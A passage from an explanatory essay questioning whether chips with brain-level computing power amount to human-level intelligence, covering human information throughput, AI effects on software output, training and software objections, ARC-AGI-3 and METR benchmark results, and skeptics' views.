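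Clock speeds seem to give the chip an even greater advantage. A GPU completes at least ten million cycles for every spike at a typical synapse, so some people conclude that AI thinks that many times faster.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that a GPU completes almost nothing useful in one cycle. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from even the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. To keep most of the chip busy, each multiplication has to be large enough to last about 100 microseconds. A big language model might need 200 in sequence for each token, which would take 20 milliseconds and limit any one user to 50 tokens a second.

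An engineer who works on AI chips replied that this limit comes from sharing circuits, and that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a network could run about a million times faster than a brain. Such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 to run a model with 175 billion parameters. Another commenter objected that signals would take too long to cross such a large chip. The engineer proposed spreading the circuits over 10,000 smaller chips with optical links, but agreed that nobody would build the machine for now, because slower systems that share circuits get more value from the same silicon.

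A model must generate each token before it can choose the next. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the H100 finishes in three minutes at 110 tokens a second, while a person saying the same words aloud would need more than an hour and a half. The chip can write for 44 other users at the same time, but this doesn't shorten the three minutes. That capacity could go to 44 other attempts at the problem, which helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. On one long argument, the chip is about 30 times as fast as a speaker, not 1,400 times, and only if its words accomplish as much as the person's.

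Comparing speed also means little unless the quality of the work is the same. A commenter gave the example of chess in 1997, when the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on home computers could also play at the level of top players, but they needed orders of magnitude more computing time.

### Ten bits a second

Words are an uneven unit because some are much easier to predict than others. Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, measured human behavior in bits instead. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They asked how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that mattered to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, uses typing as an example. Pressing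 a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second.

Slow fingers or a slow voice might explain these low rates, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. A champion at solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing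 binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, so the figure of 10 is a rough average.

The senses take in far more information than a person's behavior expresses. One of the eye's cone cells, which detect color, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behavior at about 100 million to one and consider it largely unexplained. They estimate that even a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, the same rate as a whole person's behavior.

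The main criticism is that the measure leaves out what the body does without conscious thought. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, considered the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, measured ten times a second.

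That calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely. Real postures are much more predictable, because joints move together and rarely jump from one position to another. Zheng and Meister avoid the same mistake with typing by counting one bit per character instead of counting all the keys. Even 465 bits a second would leave a gap of about two million to one between the senses and behavior.

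Another objection is that the brain unconsciously absorbs and stores a great deal of visual detail. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes. The kittens' brains partly rewired, but learning that lines fall within a 40-degree range out of a possible 180 takes only about two bits. This shows that one kind of visual learning can involve little information, though it doesn't measure everything a brain learns unconsciously.

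The comparison with the H100 is the same in bits as in words. At one bit per character, the chip's 5,000 tokens a second carry roughly 19,000 bits, about 1,400 times what the speaker produces. Most of that lead comes from processing many texts at once, which people seem unable to do. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, the gap between their senses and their behavior would be smaller, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

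The brain can do a lot of computation to produce a few bits of output. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, whether the choice takes a second or half an hour. Zheng and Meister chose tasks with a clear criterion for a correct answer, and they note that throughput would be hard to define for activities such as dancing. It is also hard to define for much professional work, where deciding what counts as a good answer is part of the job.

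### Digital workers and digital minds

Some researchers convert the world's supply of AI chips into a number of workers or minds. The result depends mostly on the exchange rate. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and different ways of equating a chip with a person give very different totals:

| How chips are converted | Human equivalents of 20 million H100s |
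|---|---|
| One brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 200,000 |
| One brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 million |
| One brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2 billion |
| One chip writes as much as 1,400 people speak | 28 billion |

The highest total is 140,000 times the lowest. The first three rows use Carlsmith's range for the brain, and the last assumes that every chip runs the 30-billion-parameter model at full load. None of the four rows accounts for which jobs the chips could do.

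Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI could affect the economy, separates the share of tasks that AI can do at all from the number of "digital workers" available to do them. It calculates both from the effective compute available for training and running AI. More chips for running existing models add digital workers, but those workers can only do tasks that AI can already do. People still have to do the remaining tasks, which can limit the output of the whole economy.

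Users of *GATE* can choose how much computation full automation requires and how easily AI can substitute for human labor, so its results are scenarios that depend on those choices. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model simplifies a great deal. The model assumes that the set of tasks is fixed, so automation creates no new ones, and it does not distinguish manual tasks from mental ones. It also leaves out the quantity and quality of training data.

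*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems that people might regard as individuals. A system qualifies if it has several, though not necessarily all, of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. It does not have to be conscious. Shiller scores each trait from one to three and squares the total, so a system with 10 points counts as about twice as "minded" as one with 7.

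Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. The first is based on demand and predicts how many people and businesses will adopt AI for each use. The second is based on supply and projects the total computing power of AI chips and the share available for digital minds. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050. The two approaches produce estimates ranging from millions to tens of billions, and Shiller's 95 percent confidence interval covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects demand to limit the number more than computing power does.

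Even an accurate count of this kind would not be a count of workers. If one group of chips gives a hundred people a virtual friend each, Shiller counts a hundred minds, because each user deals with a separate one. An unintelligent system can also count as a mind if it has a coherent personality and learns from its interactions. In Shiller's median scenario, most digital minds are companions, personal assistants and game characters made for consumers.

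### Evidence from software developers

Software is a good place to test whether more output means more value, because developers use AI heavily and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

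The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, then subtracting the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Other methods gave smaller effects, one of which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized trial.

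The extra pull requests do not seem to be padding. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. But the company's use of AI grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on its main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7.

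He and colleagues consider the results an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. AI adoption raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain is too uncertain to count as a definite effect. They also say their checks do not show how valuable the added code is.

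*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, with records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It measured activity in commits, the individual changes a developer saves. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively with a developer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

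The gains shrank at later stages. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports that the 180 percent increase in coding activity led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases (finished versions offered to users). Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the newest tools, with 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases. The researchers also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

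Neither the number of releases nor total use measures value directly. Developers can put more improvements into each release, and an app can benefit users by replacing a worse one without increasing the hours they spend on apps. Still, counting commits or lines of code would have suggested a far larger gain than the studies found in finished software.

### Whether the bottlenecks can be automated

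Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. People have to decide what software to build, review the code and release it, and faster coding does not speed up those steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other.

The standard formula for such a production process shows what 0.25 implies. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight, then

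output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, raising AI effort to 2.8 times its starting level increases output by 24 percent, and even unlimited AI effort increases it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights produce a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1.

The company that He and colleagues studied ran into such a limit in code review. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so the work per reviewer doubled. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* and the study by He and colleagues both describe organizations where people still do some essential steps. An obvious reply is that AI could do those steps too.

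The company had already begun to do this. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Even so, developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterward, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though these measures can miss defects that surface later and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

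Other evidence suggests that automated review can supplement human reviewers but has not made them unnecessary. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a report that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to address 7.5 percent of reviewers' comments. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. He and colleagues found no such increase at the company they studied.

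Some developers skip human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, but less than 30 percent of those from developers who ran fleets of AI agents. Even in early 2024, people reviewed about 50 percent of those developers' pull requests, which was less than usual, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

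The ceiling in the formula assumes that AI cannot take over the human share of the work, so it will no longer apply if AI learns to review code reliably. In *GATE*'s terms, AI could then do a larger share of tasks, whereas buying more chips for today's models only adds workers for tasks AI can already do. The current gap between coding and releases therefore does not show how much software AI will eventually produce.

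Choosing what to build may be harder to automate than checking code, because a program can be free of bugs and still be useless. AI can propose products and study what customers want, but someone still has to judge which products are worth having. Demirer and colleagues found that total use in app marketplaces stayed flat, which also points to a limit outside the companies, since customers have only so much time and attention however fast software is developed.

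## Why computing capacity does not settle general intelligence

Masayoshi Son's forecast of chips smarter than people depends on the assumption that equal computing capacity gives equal intelligence. That assumption fails if something can have at least a human brain's capacity without a person's abilities. A chip with no program, a dog's mind running at very high speed, and an elephant's brain all seem to be examples.

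### Three hard cases

Operations per second do not by themselves determine what a system can do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it does nothing useful without software. Loading an untrained language model does not change this, because the model's parameters are still random numbers. The untrained model writes gibberish, while the trained one writes essays, even though the chip does the same amount of arithmetic per token for both.

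The example of the blank chip leaves open how hard the right program is to find and whether it would need more than one chip. Defenders of the popular claim can also answer that they always meant a chip with software. But that claim covers both the chip and its software, and the data sheet describes only the chip.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of life. Suppose a human brain requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a dog's brain requires a fiftieth of that. A chip with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could then run the dog's mind at 50 times its normal speed and complete the thousand years in twenty. The chip would perform as many operations per second as a human brain, but few people would expect the dog's mind to prove a theorem.

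Vinge's thought experiment about a sped-up dog suggests that speed multiplies what a mind can already do without adding new kinds of ability. It persuades only people who share the intuition, and it assumes the dog's mind stays the same. A search that altered the mind slightly in each run and kept the improvements might eventually produce something quite different, roughly as evolution produced people from less capable animals. The thought experiment also gives no reason to doubt that speed is valuable in a mind that is already general, since a physicist running at 50 times normal speed could do a year's thinking in about a week.

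The number of neurons in a brain does not by itself determine intelligence, or elephants would be much more intelligent than people. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, reported about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But about 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as a person's.

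The number of cortical neurons is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. Researchers estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which is more than people have.

The elephant refutes Son's method of counting parts, but it is weaker evidence against brain estimates in FLOP/s. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with about four inputs each, whereas a large neuron in the cortex has thousands. Since the usual estimates count spikes arriving at synapses, the elephant's extra neurons may add little to the total. Elephants also have no hands or language, so their abilities are hard to compare with people's.

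In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Loeb (2015) explains why such counts mislead. Loeb writes that biological intelligence comes from many kinds of computation in different parts of the nervous system. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped how neurons connect, develop and learn. This organization does for a brain much of what software does for a computer, and a count of neurons leaves it out.

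### Hardware that waits for its software

Moravec and Kurzweil knew that a computer as powerful as a brain would still need a program. Carlsmith, who accepts this objection, notes that they accepted it too and offered further arguments to answer it. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software, and Moravec argued from history that better hardware leads to better software.

Hardware can be fast enough for a task years before anyone knows how to write the software, as happened with chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a study finding that a modern chess program running on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994 would have matched Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, which beat him a few years later, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Home computers in 1994 were therefore fast enough to play at the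 champion's level, but nobody knew how to write the program.

Training adds to the difficulty because it can take far more computation than running the trained system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. An H100 at its peak could classify the image in a hundred-thousandth of a second and complete the training in just under three hours. Training the largest language models would take a single H100 thousands of years. One chip might therefore be able to run a system as capable as a person even though only a company with many thousands of chips could create it. The company would have to train the system only once, because it could then copy the parameters to as many chips as it liked.

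But training is also the best reply to the software objection. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation, data and other resources into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. Nobody wrote the rules by which ResNet-152 tells a cat from a fox. If training can find programs that programmers cannot write, then hardware progress that makes computation cheaper also makes the right software easier to find.

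A rough calculation shows the limits of this reply. A 30-year-old has lived for about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many, and nobody thinks Grok 4 can do everything a 30-year-old can. The comparison favors the brain, which begins life with a structure that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. The result also depends on the brain estimate. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the lifetime total would be about a fifth of Grok 4's. Even so, the comparison suggests that the method and the data matter as well as the amount of computation.

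In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), argues from the same gap that developers must have a great deal of room to improve, because the brain learns from so little data. He also thinks that much better software could achieve far more on the chips people already own, which worries him. If he is right, the software objection holds today but could suddenly stop mattering, without any new hardware.

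Training also needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. More chips allow more attempts, but people still have to find a way to grade them.

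### What more computing power buys

Even where computing power clearly helps, ability grows more slowly than computing power does. Thompson and colleagues studied five fields and found that performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | a third of a degree more accurate |
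| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

In the Elo rating system, stronger players have higher numbers, and 242 points is about half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster. Doubling a chip's speed adds only about 73 points. Chess programs gain so little because the number of positions they examine multiplies with each move they look ahead. If each player has 10 moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means examining a million, so a program needs a hundred times as much computing power to look two moves further.

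A task can also get harder over time. At BP, the success rate for a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the company used up the easier places to drill. By these figures, BP had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep its success rate level.

Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49 and 94 percent of the variation in performance to computing power, depending on the field. The figure for chess is 88 percent, leaving 12 percent for better algorithms and everything else. These shares are hard to interpret because programs and computers improved over the same decades, and correlation can make the effect of one look like the effect of the other. The 1994 home computer is a useful check because the hardware is fixed, and the gain from better software was very large. For language models, Epoch AI estimates that about two-fifths of the growth in effective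 compute came from better algorithms.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses these findings to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* (Harris, 2024) includes Thorstad's example. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad thinks the evidence shows a much smaller gain.

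How much smaller depends on the unit. An Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's odds:

odds of winning = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

If a draw counts as half a win, a 242-point rating lead gives odds of about 4 to 1. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the odds by about 4, so the odds grow in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.6. The same chess data show linear growth in rating points and exponential growth in odds. Playing strength grows more slowly than hardware in both units, so Thorstad is right about that. But intelligence has no natural unit, so nobody can say how many times as intelligent a system has become.

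Thompson and colleagues' results still rule out the simplest version of the premise, in which doubling a chip's speed doubles what it can do. But faster chips could have large practical effects, since a few hundred Elo points separate a program that loses to the world champion from one that almost always beats him.

### Defining general intelligence

All these objections are to inferring general intelligence from computing capacity. They do not show that machines lack general intelligence, which a system could have whether it runs on one chip or ten thousand. People have to test a system to find out whether it has general intelligence, and they need a definition of the term to do so.

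Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment such as a maze or a game. V is the agent's average score in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones, which have a lower K. The formula defines a standard but is not a usable test, because no program can compute K in all cases.

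In a simplified case with only three environments, where K is 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 in the third environment and 0 in the others gets a total of 0.125, while a generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.525. A faster chip does not help the specialist, because it already has the maximum score in its own environment. It would not help the generalist either, because the agent and the environment take turns in Legg and Hutter's framework, so thinking faster does not raise the score.

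François Chollet, a software engineer, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill alone. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a single task if they build in enough knowledge or allow unlimited practice. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

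AlphaGo Zero does badly by this definition. It became far better at Go than any person, but it trained on about 5 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Faster chips would shorten the training without reducing the number of games. The program would also have to start again to learn a different game.

A system could perform well on almost every task because its developers trained it, at great expense, for almost every task. It would score highly under Legg and Hutter's formula but not under Chollet's. Today's language models somewhat resemble such a system, which helps explain why people who agree on the test results disagree about what those results mean.

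### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests based on his idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of colored squares and the permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

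People who had never seen the games solved all 135 of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. For each game, ARC Prize took the second-best of ten first-time players as its human baseline. It scores each level a system completes as

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 100 percent. A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1 percent. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves, and a faster chip earns no extra points.

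ARC Prize tests models on games it does not publish. The best scores it has verified in its standard setup rose as follows during 2026:

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | 0.5% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Better chips cannot explain a rise like this in little more than five months. The speed of a single chip grows by 36 percent a year, or about 15 percent in that time. Even training compute, which also grows because developers buy more chips, roughly doubles. Part of the jump comes from the scoring formula, which exaggerates differences in efficiency. A model that finished every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1 percent, and one that used 1.26 times as many would score 63 percent. But the early models also left most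 levels unsolved.

Software outside the model also has a large effect on the score. A harness is the program that passes each screen to the model, returns the model's actions to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7 percent.

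More reasoning per move also reduced the total cost, because Astra solved the games in fewer actions. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort for about $48,000, and 62.7 percent at maximum effort for less money.

GPT-5.6 Sol gained even more in relative terms. OpenAI credits the model with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and was puzzled that it did so badly at simple games. The official harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarized old history, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new overall score as 38.3 percent,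 probably on the published games, which are easier for the models than the hidden ones.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness, software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan moves. They report scores of 99 percent on the published games with two Anthropic models and 95 percent with Sol, which had scored 13 percent on those games without the harness. ARC Prize has not verified these results, and the researchers reran the games with poor scores and kept the better attempt. But they did not change the models' parameters, so the improvement came from the harness and the extra attempts.

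A harness can also hide a lack of general ability. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a harness built by hand for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar one. Most of the relevant intelligence behind the first result came from the people who wrote the harness. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses designed for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if developers report them along with the cost.

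Some of the progress may reflect practice at this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private test of interactive puzzles on which Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move in a game built around common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

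OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize does not consider a near-perfect score on its puzzles proof of AGI, because they are closed and predictable and leave out much of the real world's complexity. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The results are good evidence that a machine can now learn some unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, whereas in March there was almost none.

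### Longer tasks and real work

Most human work takes longer than a game. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length, called the horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may finish them much sooner. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon of the leading models has recently doubled about every four months.

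This method stops working when a model can complete nearly all the tasks, because METR then has to extrapolate a horizon beyond the longest ones. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and the strongest model had already reached that point. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on them.

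In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

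Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons of this kind badly overstate what AI can do at work, because test designers favor tasks that a computer can grade, which are tidier than real jobs. Naam relies partly on figures OpenAI collected from its own researchers' use of AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. These rates imply a horizon of perhaps three hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's earlier tasks ran out.

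The same figures also show rapid improvement. Between March and October 2026, success doubled from 23 percent on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled from 13 percent on the longer ones. Naam replies that progress on real tasks has still been much slower than forecasts based on METR's chart. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs but only 25 percent when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models.

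Epoch AI tested six models on real work from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. Reliability is part of the problem. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once, and an employer might not know which ones.

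In other kinds of work, the newest models surpass experienced professionals. Hotz had expected progress to level off in the spring of 2026 and now calls that view dumb. By the end of November, he found that Astra often wrote better short pieces of code than he would, and that one of Google's models could beat him at writing low-level GPU programs.

AI models' uneven results are difficult to express as one level of intelligence. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index at the time. Its mathematics score of 170 was a record, but its software engineering score of 164 was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls the later Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI," according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

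A more basic gap is in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A person who works out a game's rules on Monday still knows them on Tuesday. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, so the model can keep what it works out later only in notes or other stored text. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares current AI to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is always the first day at work, as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports.

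Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much memory matters even within one game, since the harnesses differed mainly in what the model could keep. Good notes can make up for some of the missing ability, as they do for people with poor memories, but they don't build skill the way practice does. An H100 can do the arithmetic needed to update a model's parameters, but training a network on something new can damage what it already knows, and faster chips don't solve that problem.

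### What the skeptics dispute

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, doubts that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. He argues that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves, and that planning actions requires this knowledge. He also notes that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models have taken in as text. This is compatible with Hotz's surprise at how little data the brain gets, because a child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on but also takes in a large amount of visual data.

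Recent robotics results weaken LeCun's argument but do not settle the question. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots, and Anthropic says it can do some robot tasks it was not explicitly trained to do. But RoboDojo is a simulation, and Anthropic's demonstrations with robots, which include unscrewing a bottle cap, fall well short of what a child can do with two hands. These models learn from images as well as text, so their success does not contradict LeCun's claim that text alone is insufficient.

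Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complains that executives announce historic breakthroughs in AI without defining what they mean. He also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. His demand for definitions is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who says that a chip equals a brain. The rehiring is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models fall short of its employees, although a company can also rehire because it cut too many jobs or business improved. Such evidence covers only particular systems at a particular time, and next year's models may succeed at the same jobs on the same chips.

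Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject the comparison altogether. They say there is "no single ladder" that people and machines both climb. AI far surpasses people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, and people overlook this because the systems talk like people. In their view, it is a mistake to ask whether a chip is as intelligent as a person, however many operations the chip performs.

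One reply is that a single scale is possible if people agree on how much each task should count. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, and Epoch AI's index combines many tests. But different weights would produce different rankings, so the choice of weights needs a justification, and the number of operations a chip performs cannot provide one. If there is no single scale, as Riemer and Peter argue, then machines can be neither level with people nor below them. Only particular abilities can be compared, and the results can change quickly. In March 2026, for example, ordinary people could do the games in ARC-AGI-3 and AI could not.

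## Whether a brain-equal chip would bring a singularity

People who predict a singularity from chip speeds tend to conflate three events: a single chip matching a single brain, all the world's AI chips together matching all the world's brains, and machines improving themselves in a loop, with each generation designing a better one. The first two require only enough computation, but the third requires machines that are good at designing machines.

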